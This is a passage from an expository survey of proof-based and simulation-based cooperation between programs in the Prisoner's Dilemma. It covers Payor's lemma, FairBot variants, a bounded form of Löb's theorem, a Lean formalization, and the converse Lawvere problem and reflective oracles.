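The proof also does not use the third derivability condition. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out that the lemma therefore holds in every normal modal logic, the family of logics in which the first two conditions hold.

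In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, Critch (2023) explains the lemma in terms of a group. Let x mean "everyone in the group cooperates". Then □x → x means that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. Critch calls this property trustworthiness. By the lemma, a group will cooperate if it provably cooperates whenever it can verify its own trustworthiness.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* turns this into a rule for any number of players. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let □E mean that every player's proof system proves E. Each player cooperates if its own proof system proves □E → E. Together, these rules give □(□E → E) → E, so by the lemma everyone cooperates. The proof takes about six lines, compared with about eighteen for a version that first proves Löb's theorem.

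For two players, the corresponding program A cooperates exactly when PA proves "if PA proves that A cooperates, then B cooperates". In symbols, with A and B again standing for the two acts of cooperation, A ↔ □(□A → B). This looks like a new program, but it is FairBot again:

1. If PA proves B, it also proves □A → B. So □B → A.
2. If A is true, the proof that A's program looks for exists. PA can verify that it exists, so PA proves A. So A → □A.
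3. If A is true, PA proves □A → B. By step 2 it also proves A, and therefore □A. So it proves B, which gives A → □B.

Steps 1 and 3 together give A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's rule. A commenter on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation* gave this argument, and *Is there only one FairBot* reaches the same conclusion from the uniqueness of modal fixed points. Payor also proposed several related rules in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, and later added a note that they may be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought. The proof of the lemma needs no diagonal sentence, but A's rule still mentions A, so a programmer needs the recursion theorem to write the program.

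The equivalence rules out one way the new rule could make A cooperate with everyone. The sentence □A → B is true whenever □A is false, so A would cooperate with any program if it found a proof that its own cooperation is unprovable. From such a proof, PA could prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if PA is consistent, A never finds one.

The lemma may matter more for agents that use probabilities. *Comparing Payor & Löb* describes it as the more promising starting point, though the post doesn't give a decision procedure. One reason is that when □x is read as "x has a probability of at least 90%", the full second condition fails, but line 2 of the proof needs only a small part of it, which is that whatever follows logically from x is at least as probable as x.

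A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot* describes an alternative to FairBot that also consults no third program. It cooperates when PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates (A ↔ □□B). By Löb's theorem it cooperates with its copies, and if PA is sound, nobody can exploit it. But PrudentBot defects against it, because PrudentBot needs a proof in PA+1 that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and to prove that about this program, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. Two well-behaved programs thus fail to cooperate because of a technical difference in what they prove. *Comparing Payor & Löb* objects to this kind of fragility. If someone trusts two theories about equally, the choice between them shouldn't decide whether a deal goes through.

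### Simulation with random stopping

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network. Running the opponent is much easier, if something stops the two programs from simulating each other forever.

Oesterheld's 2019 solution is the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the resulting action.

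Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each run has a 90% chance of starting another, so the chance of reaching n nested simulations is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for n = 50 and approaches zero as n grows. The average number of nested simulations is 9. The innermost program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on outwards, so both players cooperate with probability 1. The earlier step-counting argument doesn't apply because each run makes its own random draws, so an outer run can take longer than the run it simulates without contradiction.

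To see whether anyone can gain by switching, note that in this Prisoner's Dilemma cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Suppose a player switches to a program that defects with probability q. The simulated program receives the same input as the real one and can't tell which it is, so it also defects with probability q. The ε-grounded program defects only if it runs a simulation and sees a defection, which has probability (1 − ε)q. The player who switched therefore earns

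3(1 − (1 − ε)q) − (1 − q) = 2 − (2 − 3ε)q.

With ε = 0.1 this payoff is 2 − 1.7q, so a program that always defects (q = 1) gets 0.3. Switching never increases the payoff as long as ε is at most 2/3, the limit Oesterheld gives. Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable, because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε.

The method resembles a repeated game in which each simulation is an earlier round. A program can respond to the simulated action in some way other than copying it, which gives further equilibria. But it sees only one earlier round, and with three players the regress returns. Suppose each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both opponents. Let f be the probability that a run ends. Either it stops at once or both simulations have to end, so

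f = ε + (1 − ε)f².

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that when ε is below 1/2, f can't exceed the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, that solution is 1/9, and eight out of nine runs never end.

In the paper's remedy, the program randomly chooses which round it is in before simulating anything. It then runs every program with random inputs that place the simulated program in an earlier round. The round numbers keep falling, so the process ends however many players there are. The program must also store and reuse results, since otherwise the average running time can be infinite.

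The range of equilibria then depends on whether the programs share a source of randomness. If they do, they can achieve any combination of average payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions, provided each player gets more than they could secure against the others' worst behaviour. If each program has only its own random numbers, the same holds for payoffs reachable by independent choices in games like this Prisoner's Dilemma, where each action adds a fixed amount to every player's payoff, but it does not hold for all games.

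In the paper's counterexample, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the cooperators get nothing. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector. Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, and all the simulations within any one run show the same choice. Each of the others then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other, so they both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 earns at least 10.75 on average against this punishment. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still earns more than 10. The paper proves that, without shared randomness, no programs that rely on simulation alone can sustain full cooperation here, under a mild condition that stops them from punishing others by running forever.

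Simulation doesn't always need random stopping. In one of the paper's trust games, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends the money, it doubles, and player 2 can keep all $6 or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the money, and player 1's program simulates it before deciding. This causes no infinite regress because player 2's program runs no simulations. With only one simulation, however, player 2 could gain by switching to a program that keeps all $6 with probability q. It would earn (1 − q)(2 + 4q) on average, which reaches $2.25 at q = 1/4, compared with $2 for always returning the money. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only when both return it, player 2 earns (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) on average, which is never more than $2.

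### Cooperation across methods

Players who choose their programs separately may choose different methods. Oesterheld examined whether the resulting programs still cooperate with each other, starting with FairBot against the ε-grounded program. Let F be "FairBot cooperates" and G be "the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability 1".

1. FairBot's rule gives □G → F.
2. If FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded program either cooperates at once or copies that cooperation. So F → G.
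3. Together these give □G → G, and by Löb's theorem PA proves G. FairBot finds the proof, and both cooperate.

Critch and colleagues had proposed a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Against the ε-grounded program, that statement is step 2, so we don't need Löb's theorem for this match.

PrudentBot has to be modified to cooperate with the ε-grounded program, because that program cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, and so no sound theory can prove that it always defects against DefectBot. Oesterheld's modified PrudentBot instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, they cooperate when θ is 0.9, but PrudentBot defects when θ is 0.95.

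With these settings and ε no greater than 2/3, any pair of the four programs cooperates and forms an equilibrium. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, cooperates with none of them. Players therefore don't have to agree on a method in advance, as long as they avoid CliqueBot.

### Which equilibrium, and how much transparency

Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, so we need to explain why players would end up with the cooperative ones. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight programs, including a FairBot with a limited search. They found three kinds of equilibria: full cooperation, full defection, and a mixture in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18. They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common, and every population ended in full cooperation. With three other collections of programs, at least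 97.5% of populations did. This is some evidence that cooperation can win out, but only among the programs the researchers chose.

In other games the choice can be harder. Barasz and colleagues note that counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot would turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem, but would not solve that problem. Three players dividing a prize by majority vote could read each other's code perfectly and still have no obvious division to agree on.

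A more basic objection is that real players can't read each other's code. LaVictoire and colleagues treat full access as the limiting case of the partial information real agents have about each other. Barasz and colleagues concede that perfect exchange of code is artificial and only very slightly resembles people's ability to read each other. They also don't think the results transfer easily to governments or companies.

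Duclaux and colleagues model the cases in between, where each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. They prove that partial information can be worthless. If both players can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they prefer, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the original game, at least when players don't choose their programs at random. Both players then defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Testing a program on sample inputs has this weakness if the program can distinguish the tests from the real game.

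When the information reveals something about behaviour, cooperation can appear suddenly. In one experiment, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least 80% probability to facing an opponent they would be willing to cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency. The exact thresholds vary with the eight programs used and with how the researchers resolved a few matches whose outcome depends on an open question about proof length. Resolving those matches the other way still produced full cooperation at high transparency, but without a single clean threshold.

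## Cooperation when the search for proofs is limited

DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", is a version of FairBot that can run as a real program because it checks only strings of at most k symbols. It cooperates if one of these strings is a proof that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Like FairBot, it is unexploitable.

It is less obvious that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy. Löb's theorem shows that a proof of cooperation exists for two FairBots, but not how long it is. If the shortest proof has k + 1 symbols, two copies of DupocBot(k) defect.

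### Why a limit seems fatal

The most direct way to prove what a program outputs is to write down its run and check each step, but a proof of at most k symbols can't do this for DupocBot(k) when its search goes through a huge number of strings, as it may. The sample code in the paper by Critch and colleagues uses an alphabet of 100 characters, which gives 10²⁰ strings of length 10 alone. Even if the search stopped as soon as it found a proof, a full record of the run would include the check of that proof, so a proof consisting of this record would have to be longer than itself.

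For large k, DupocBot(k)'s search does find a proof of cooperation, although Critch and colleagues discuss other arguments that make defection look inevitable. One argument works upwards from smaller limits, but DupocBot(k) never checks what versions with smaller limits do. Another is that cooperation and defection both look consistent, which suggests that no short proof could decide between them. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, about 95% predicted that the search would find nothing.

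A proof can avoid describing the search by reasoning about every k at once. The program's code implies that, for every k, if a proof of at most k symbols shows that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy, then DupocBot(k) does cooperate. The argument treats k as a variable, so its length doesn't depend on k. To apply it to a particular limit, we only have to write down the number, and one billion takes 30 binary digits.

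### Löb's theorem with proof lengths

Critch recalls in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people expected limited programs to cooperate in this way, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious. Critch (2016) gave one, later published as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019).

Let S be the programs' proof system, let □ₖ refer to proofs in S, and let p[k] be a statement about the number k. Suppose that for some k₁,

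S proves "for every k > k₁, □ₖp[k] → p[k]".

Then there is a threshold k₂ such that

S proves "for every k > k₂, p[k]".

S must be able to express every computable function, use abbreviations within proofs and write the number k in about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. It must also be able to check its own proofs concisely enough that, if φ has a proof of n symbols, S can prove □ₙφ in at most e(n) symbols. Critch's general theorem allows e to be any increasing computable function, provided the search limit grows fast enough to match. Critch and colleagues assume that e(n) is a constant multiple of n.

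The proof follows the one for Löb's theorem but keeps count of symbols. Let m be (lg k)², rounded down. This is far smaller than k when k is large: for k = 1,000,000,000, m is 893. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ[k] equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most m symbols, then p[k]". The argument inside S then runs as follows:

| Line | For all sufficiently large k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ[k] ↔ (□ₘψ[k] → p[k]) | diagonal lemma |
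| 2 | If □ₘψ[k], then "□ₘψ[k] → p[k]" has a proof slightly longer than m | line 1 |
| 3 | If □ₘψ[k], then "□ₘψ[k]" has a proof of at most e(m) symbols | cost of checking a proof |
| 4 | If □ₘψ[k], then □ₖp[k] | lines 2 and 3, since the total length is below k |
| 5 | □ₘψ[k] → p[k] | line 4 and the assumption |
| 6 | ψ[k] | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | □ₘψ[k] | lines 1 to 6 give a short proof of ψ[k] |
| 8 | p[k] | lines 5 and 7 |

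Line 7 works because lines 1 to 6 are a single proof of fixed length that covers all large k. The version for a particular k adds only a constant multiple of lg k symbols, so for large k it has fewer than (lg k)² symbols.

Now let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy". The program's code provides the assumption, so one proof of fixed length covers every k above the threshold. Again, filling in a particular k adds only a constant multiple of lg k symbols. Once k is large enough, the resulting proof fits within k symbols, and both copies find it.

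Stevens objected that the threshold for "large enough" in the 2016 version might not be an ordinary number. PA has non-standard models, which satisfy all its axioms but contain extra "numbers" greater than every ordinary number. If the threshold were one of these, no real program could have a high enough limit. Later statements of the theorem avoid this by asserting, outside S, that an ordinary natural number serves as the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues proved this form of the theorem in Lean.

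Levine's survey refers to a "repaired cooperation argument" and to the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, but doesn't explain either phrase or identify the fault that needed repair. Internal domination is probably the condition behind line 4, where S itself has to prove that k eventually exceeds the length of the proofs. It isn't enough for this to be true, because the argument takes place inside S. The survey leaves the details to an online collection of problems, which Levine released after Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of them.

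### Surprising match-ups

CupodBot(k), short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent defects against it. If S is sound, CupodBot(k) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. When k = 10, it cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short, but when k = 10⁹, enough for about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

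Critch and colleagues proved that, for large k, two CupodBots defect against each other while two DupocBots cooperate, even though CupodBot seems friendlier. The proof for CupodBot is the proof for DupocBot with C and D exchanged. As with unlimited searches, each pair takes the action that finding a proof would trigger.

CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols for the conditional "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". Suppose two copies play each other, and "both cooperate" has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. Adding a fixed number c of symbols turns it into a proof of the conditional, since a conditional is true if its second half is. If k is at least 2c, the new proof has at most k symbols, so both copies cooperate. A short proof that both cooperate would therefore guarantee that they do, and by the bounded theorem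 such a proof exists when k is large. The same argument shows that CIMCIC and DupocBot cooperate with each other.

Programs that randomise can also cooperate in this way. Suppose a program cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, or q² if their random draws are independent. For q = 0.9, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.81.

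DupocBot also cooperates with many programs unlike itself. Roughly, the opponent only has to cooperate with every program whose cooperation is easy to verify. If DupocBot can't analyse an opponent's code within its limit, it defects, which gives programmers a reason to write code that others can understand.

Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions could use the same idea. Two companies could each adopt a policy of cooperating once they know the other will, inspect each other's policies, and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. The statement would be circular, but the two policies would make it true. Critch and colleagues advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to adopt policies like DupocBot's rather than CupodBot's. The analogy is looser than the theorem, because the companies' staff would have to accept the statement as evidence for itself.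 Critch and colleagues only conjecture that Löb's theorem can be proved this way, with a proof that refers to itself as a whole and needs no special sentence ψ.

That conjecture is the first of the paper's ten open problems. Three others concern the outcomes of single matches, which the bounded theorem alone did not seem to settle. The table compares the two papers' results for large k:

| Match | Critch and colleagues | Duclaux and colleagues |
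|---|---|---|
| DupocBot and its copy | C, C | C, C |
| CupodBot and its copy | D, D | D, D |
| CIMCIC and its copy | C, C | C, C |
| DupocBot and CupodBot | open, conjectured D, C | D, C |
| DupocBot and DIMCID | open | D, D |
| DIMCID and CooperateBot | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot and CIMCIC | open, but not D, C | C, C or C, D or D, D, depending on proof lengths |

### Exchanging the two actions

Critch and colleagues saw a gap in a symmetry argument that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. The argument is that the two programs look like mirror images, so they should take opposite actions when they meet, and DupocBot would have to be the one that defects because it is unexploitable. But exchanging C and D in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker. If the checker encodes C as 0 and D as 1, for example, a proof about one action could be shorter than the matching proof about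 the other.

Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by choosing a proof system that treats the actions alike. Their system S is PA with an extra constant for each action and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. The new proof is valid because PA's own axioms don't contain the constants and S includes the extra axiom in both orders.

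Proofs also have to mention programs. If they did so by code number, exchanging the constants would leave the number unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name from the two constants, so that the exchange turns it into the name of the mirror-image program. The match then has only one possible outcome:

1. DupocBot(k) looks for a proof that CupodBot(k) cooperates with it. CupodBot(k) looks for a proof that DupocBot(k) defects against it.
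2. Exchanging the actions turns each of these sentences into the other, so either both have proofs of at most k symbols or neither does.
3. If both did, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is impossible if S is sound.
4. So neither search succeeds. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This argument doesn't use Löb's theorem, so it holds for every k. But it depends on the symmetry of S, so it doesn't cover a proof system that treats the actions differently.

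Duclaux and colleagues also correct an error about DIMCID ("defect if my cooperation implies defection"). DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent defects". Critch and colleagues marked its match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. But a conditional with a false "if" clause is true, as in the five-and-ten problem. Adding a few symbols to a proof that DIMCID defects therefore gives a proof of the conditional, which makes DIMCID defect. By the bounded theorem, such a proof exists once k is large enough, whatever the opponent does, so DIMCID defects even against CooperateBot.

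DIMCID thus defects against every opponent for large k. DupocBot therefore can't find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too. CIMCIC doesn't have the same problem. If there were a proof within the limit that CIMCIC defects, CIMCIC would cooperate, so a sound system has no such proof.

### Checking the theory in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues proved all these results in Lean, with a library of about 159,000 lines. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code over about two months. Lean checks every proof, so readers don't have to trust the agents. Readers still need to confirm that ten basic definitions, including those of proof length and of what a program plays, match the intended concepts.

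About 96,000 of the lines prove that S can check its own proofs with a limited amount of work. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the work was proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only requires checking proofs that are very short compared with k.

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an earlier Lean formalization presented in 2026, covered nine programs. People wrote the original proofs, and a system of AI agents then re-proved 40 of the 45 match results without help.

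The larger library makes it possible to calculate equilibria from proved outcomes. In the game with eight programs, every fully cooperative equilibrium has both players submitting DupocBot with a probability of at least 1/9. The rest goes to CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. Mutual cooperation pays 2, so no other program may average more than 2 against the mixture. Two programs account for the 1/9:

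- DefectBot earns 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against the other two, so CooperateBot's share can't exceed 2/3.
- OBot cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. It earns 2 against CooperateBot, 3 against TitForTatBot and 0 against DupocBot, so DupocBot's share must be at least half of TitForTatBot's.

DupocBot and TitForTatBot therefore share at least 1/3 of the probability, and DupocBot has at least a third of that. In the simulations, DupocBot survived in all 1,000 populations, and 955 of them ended with a mixture of all three programs. The library also covers the games with partial transparency.

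### Proving that a search fails

Twelve programs can form 78 pairs, including each program paired with a copy of itself. The library contains proofs of the outcome for 69 of them. For the other nine, a Lean proof shows that the outcome depends on whether a certain true sentence has a proof of at most k symbols. All nine involve DupocBot or CIMCIC.

DupocBot's match with DBot is one of the nine. DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite of what the opponent does there. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a proof of this that is at most k symbols long. The proof has to show that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, and therefore that a search through all proofs of up to k symbols finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If such a proof exists, both programs cooperate. Otherwise, DupocBot defects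 and exploits DBot.

When a search of length k fails, S cannot always prove the result within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a self-defeating program, AntiBot(k), which resembles Fenner's program with a limit added. When AntiBot(k) meets its own copy, it searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it defects. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects.

1. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and S would have proved a false sentence. S is sound, so the search fails.
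2. AntiBot therefore defects, and the sentence "AntiBot defects" is true.
3. If S could always prove the result of a failed search within k symbols, it would prove "AntiBot defects" within k symbols. The search would then have succeeded, which contradicts step 1.

So at least one failed search needs a certificate longer than k symbols. S can still prove that AntiBot defects, but only with a proof too long for AntiBot to find.

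The AntiBot example doesn't settle the match with DBot, where DupocBot searches for a different false sentence, "DefectBot cooperates". The outcome there depends on how long a proof S needs for a limited form of its own consistency. Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". S can prove Con(n) for any particular n, because only finitely many strings are that short. Suppose S proves within k symbols that "DefectBot cooperates" has no proof of at most k symbols. Since every sentence follows from a contradiction in a few more steps, S has also proved Con(n) for some n only slightly smaller than k.

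If DupocBot finds the proof it needs about DBot, S can therefore prove Con(n) in about n symbols. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Friedman and Pudlák showed that a proof of Con(n) needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε greater than 0. This bound doesn't rule out a proof of about n symbols. Whether one exists is still an open question, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem.

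Proofs that two DupocBots cooperate avoid the problem because they only need to show that a search succeeds, whereas PrudentBot has to show that a search fails. When its searches are unlimited, PrudentBot does this in PA+1. There is also a version that limits both searches to k, which answers another of the ten open problems. Whether this version cooperates with DupocBot, or even with its own copy, again depends on whether the certificates fit within the limit. If they don't, it defects against both.

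The main equilibrium results assume that the certificates don't fit. If they do fit, DupocBot cooperates with DBot and with EBot, another program that simulates its opponents. The eight-program game then gains two partly cooperative equilibria, and 959 of 1,000 simulated populations reach full cooperation, down from all 1,000. The other 41 were still defecting when the simulations ended.

### How large the limit must be

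For two DupocBots, the theorems guarantee that a threshold exists but don't give its value. Part of the argument in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion* relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that certain proofs exist but gives no information about their length. Very small limits certainly fail, because a proof in S is at least as long as the sentence it proves.

The proved upper bound on the work needed to check a proof is too high to give a practical estimate. If we ignore all constants, (lg k)¹⁶ stays below k only once k exceeds about 2¹⁰⁸, a 33-digit number. This threshold comes from the bound, and the actual work and threshold could be much lower.

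A program that tries every string could not feasibly reach even a modest threshold, because the number of strings grows exponentially with k. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs would do instead of running them. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried the known proof of cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. They conjecture that a DupocBot with a well-guided search could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer. However, a proof prepared in advance fits particular programs, so the more the two programs differ, the more they have to search.

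Levine poses the general question as an open problem. If □P → P has a proof with k symbols, how many symbols does the shortest proof of P need? A polynomial answer with explicit constants would show how large a search limit is sufficient. Levine proposes starting with a weak proof system and two specific programs, and recording the smallest search limit at which they cooperate. Repeating this with increasingly long programs would show whether that limit grows polynomially with code length.

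## Random choice, reflective oracles and the converse of Lawvere's theorem

Every predictor that must output either C or D is wrong about the contrarian program, because swapping C and D has no fixed point. If a predictor instead outputs a probability p that a program will cooperate, and the program then cooperates with probability 1 − p, the prediction p = 1/2 is correct.

Every continuous response allows a correct prediction. Let α be a continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself, and suppose that the program cooperates with probability α(p) when the predictor announces p. The difference α(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by continuity it equals 0 for some p in [0, 1], and that p is a correct prediction. If α(p) = 1 − p², for example, the correct prediction is about 0.618. The general result is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem,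 which covers continuous functions from a closed ball of any finite dimension to itself. A discontinuous response may allow no correct prediction. If the program cooperates for certain when p is below 1/2 and otherwise defects, every prediction is wrong.

Lawvere's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a representing table whose entries are probabilities, as long as all the allowed functions are continuous. It also doesn't show that such a table exists.

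### A space of agents that contains every policy

In March 2017, Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, asked whether there is a topological space X of possible agents with a continuous map from agents to policies that reaches every policy. A topological space is a set with enough structure to determine which functions are continuous. A policy is a continuous function from X to [0, 1] that gives the probability of cooperating with each agent. E(a, x) is the probability that agent a cooperates with agent x, so row a of E is agent a's policy.

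If this map is continuous, a small change to an agent makes only a small change to its policy. If it reaches every policy, the space includes every continuous way of responding to other agents. Garrabrant called the question the converse Lawvere problem. Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from a table, whereas here the fixed points are known to exist and the problem is to find a table.

Another reason to look for X is that it would link two groups of mathematical results. Lawvere's theorem connects the results of Cantor, Gödel and Tarski, while Brouwer's theorem and its generalisations are used to prove that games have Nash equilibria. If X existed, the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's theorem would follow from Lawvere's theorem.

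If the entries are points on a circle instead of numbers in [0, 1], no table exists, because a quarter turn of the circle has no fixed point. So any construction for [0, 1] that would work equally well for a circle must contain a mistake.

Sam Eisenstat ruled out the second variant, in which each policy belongs to exactly one agent and similar policies belong to similar agents. The row for α(E(x, x)) would then change continuously with α, and so would the fixed point that Lawvere's calculation produces. But no rule can choose fixed points continuously. Let α(x) = 3x² − 2x³ + t, with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. When t = −0.1, the only fixed point is 0. As t increases, this fixed point rises to about 0.21 and then vanishes at t ≈ 0.096, leaving 1 as the only fixed point, so any rule must jump at or before that point.

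### The true FairBot

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, describes an agent that a slightly stronger version of the table would provide. This true FairBot, F, cooperates with every opponent x with exactly the probability that x cooperates with F:

E(F, x) = E(x, F) for every x.

The original problem provides something close to this. For any agent a, the function that sends x to E(x, a) is a continuous policy, so some agent a′ treats every x as x treats a. But a′ may differ from a. To make them the same, Garrabrant requires the map from agents to policies to be ubiquitous, meaning that for every continuous recipe g that assigns a policy to each agent, some agent b has the policy g(b). This condition is a continuous counterpart of the recursion theorem. If g assigns the same policy to every agent, the condition implies that some agent has that policy, so a solution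 to the ubiquitous version also solves the original problem. The true FairBot comes from the recipe that assigns to agent b the policy "cooperate with x as often as x cooperates with b".

The same method gives an UnfairBot, which cooperates with x with probability 1 minus the probability that x cooperates with it. Let p be the probability that FairBot cooperates in each of these matches:

| Opponent | Equations | FairBot cooperates with probability |
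|---|---|---|
| cooperates with probability 0.3 | p = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability q | p = q and q = 1 − p | 1/2 |
| a copy of FairBot | p = p | any value from 0 to 1 |

If both programs had to choose C or D for certain, the second match would be a contradiction.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, an opponent that cooperates with FairBot with probability q earns 3q − q = 2q on average, so it does best by always cooperating. But when two FairBots play each other, the equation permits any probability of cooperation from 0 to 1. The true FairBot lacks the asymmetry that makes two proof-based FairBots cooperate, so its definition doesn't determine what two copies do.

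### Attempts to prove that no such space exists

Several restricted versions of the original problem have negative answers. In the online discussion of the problem, David Simmons considered spaces in which agents have distances between them and required policies to be uniformly continuous, meaning that a given precision in the output needs only a fixed precision in the input, the same everywhere. For any uniformly continuous table, he constructed a policy that needs more precise input than any row does, so it isn't in the table. The same idea excludes a large class of spaces with ordinary continuity. A separate argument excludes every manifold (a space that resembles ordinary Euclidean space at close range) and every countable union of manifolds.

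*Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020) argues that no topological space solves the problem. Lawvere's proof is constructive, because it calculates a fixed point from α and the table. Brouwer's theorem is not constructive in general, since some computable functions from a square to itself have no computable fixed point. McCallum supposes that a table exists and uses set theory to reduce it to a version that fits inside a small model of arithmetic. He then chooses a continuous function from [0, 1] to itself that belongs to the model but has no fixed point there. Lawvere's calculation would produce one, which is a contradiction.

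But no such function exists on [0, 1]. Suppose a program can calculate α(x) to any precision. If some fraction is a fixed point of α, that fixed point is computable. If no fraction is, then α(1/2) differs from 1/2, and a precise enough calculation shows which is larger. This identifies a half of the interval that contains a fixed point, and repeated halving calculates a fixed point to any precision. The model contains everything computable from its members, so it contains a fixed point of every such α in it. Computable functions without computable fixed points exist only in two or more dimensions, and McCallum's argument concerns only one, so as written it doesn't settle the problem.

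McCallum also offered a partial positive result, in which the same set of agents has two different topologies, but the circle is a problem here too. His only condition on the space of values that excludes the circle is that the space can shrink continuously to a point within itself. He says the proof makes no essential use of this condition. But without it, the result would imply that every continuous function from the circle to itself has a fixed point, and a quarter turn has none.

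The paper attracted little discussion. McCallum announced it in a forum post, *Scott Garrabrant’s problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, where Alex Mennen corrected a side remark about computational complexity but didn't address the main proof. Higuchi's survey, which covers work up to October 2026, describes the scope of McCallum's paper but doesn't reproduce its topological proofs. Neither version of the problem is settled, though a sound proof that the original has no solution would settle both.

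### Reflective oracles

Computability offers another way to approach the question. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, defined an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can consult the same device. The machines can also flip coins. A query consists of a machine M and a fraction p between 0 and 1, and asks roughly whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle O answers 1 for yes or 0 for no, possibly at random, and its answers to different calls are independent. It is reflective if, for every query (M, p):

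- when M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1 for certain;
- when M outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, O answers 0 for certain.

In all other cases, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. If M always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle has this freedom only when p equals the probability that M outputs 1. If M may run forever, the oracle has this freedom over a range of values of p. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must answer 1 when p is below 0.3 and 0 when p is above 0.5, but it may give either answer when p is from 0.3 to 0.5.

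Suppose a machine M queries the oracle about (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability q, then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. If q is below 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then answer 1 for certain, which makes q equal to 1.
2. If q is above 1/2, M outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then answer 0 for certain, which makes q equal to 0.
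3. Both cases are contradictory, so q = 1/2, and M outputs each number half the time.

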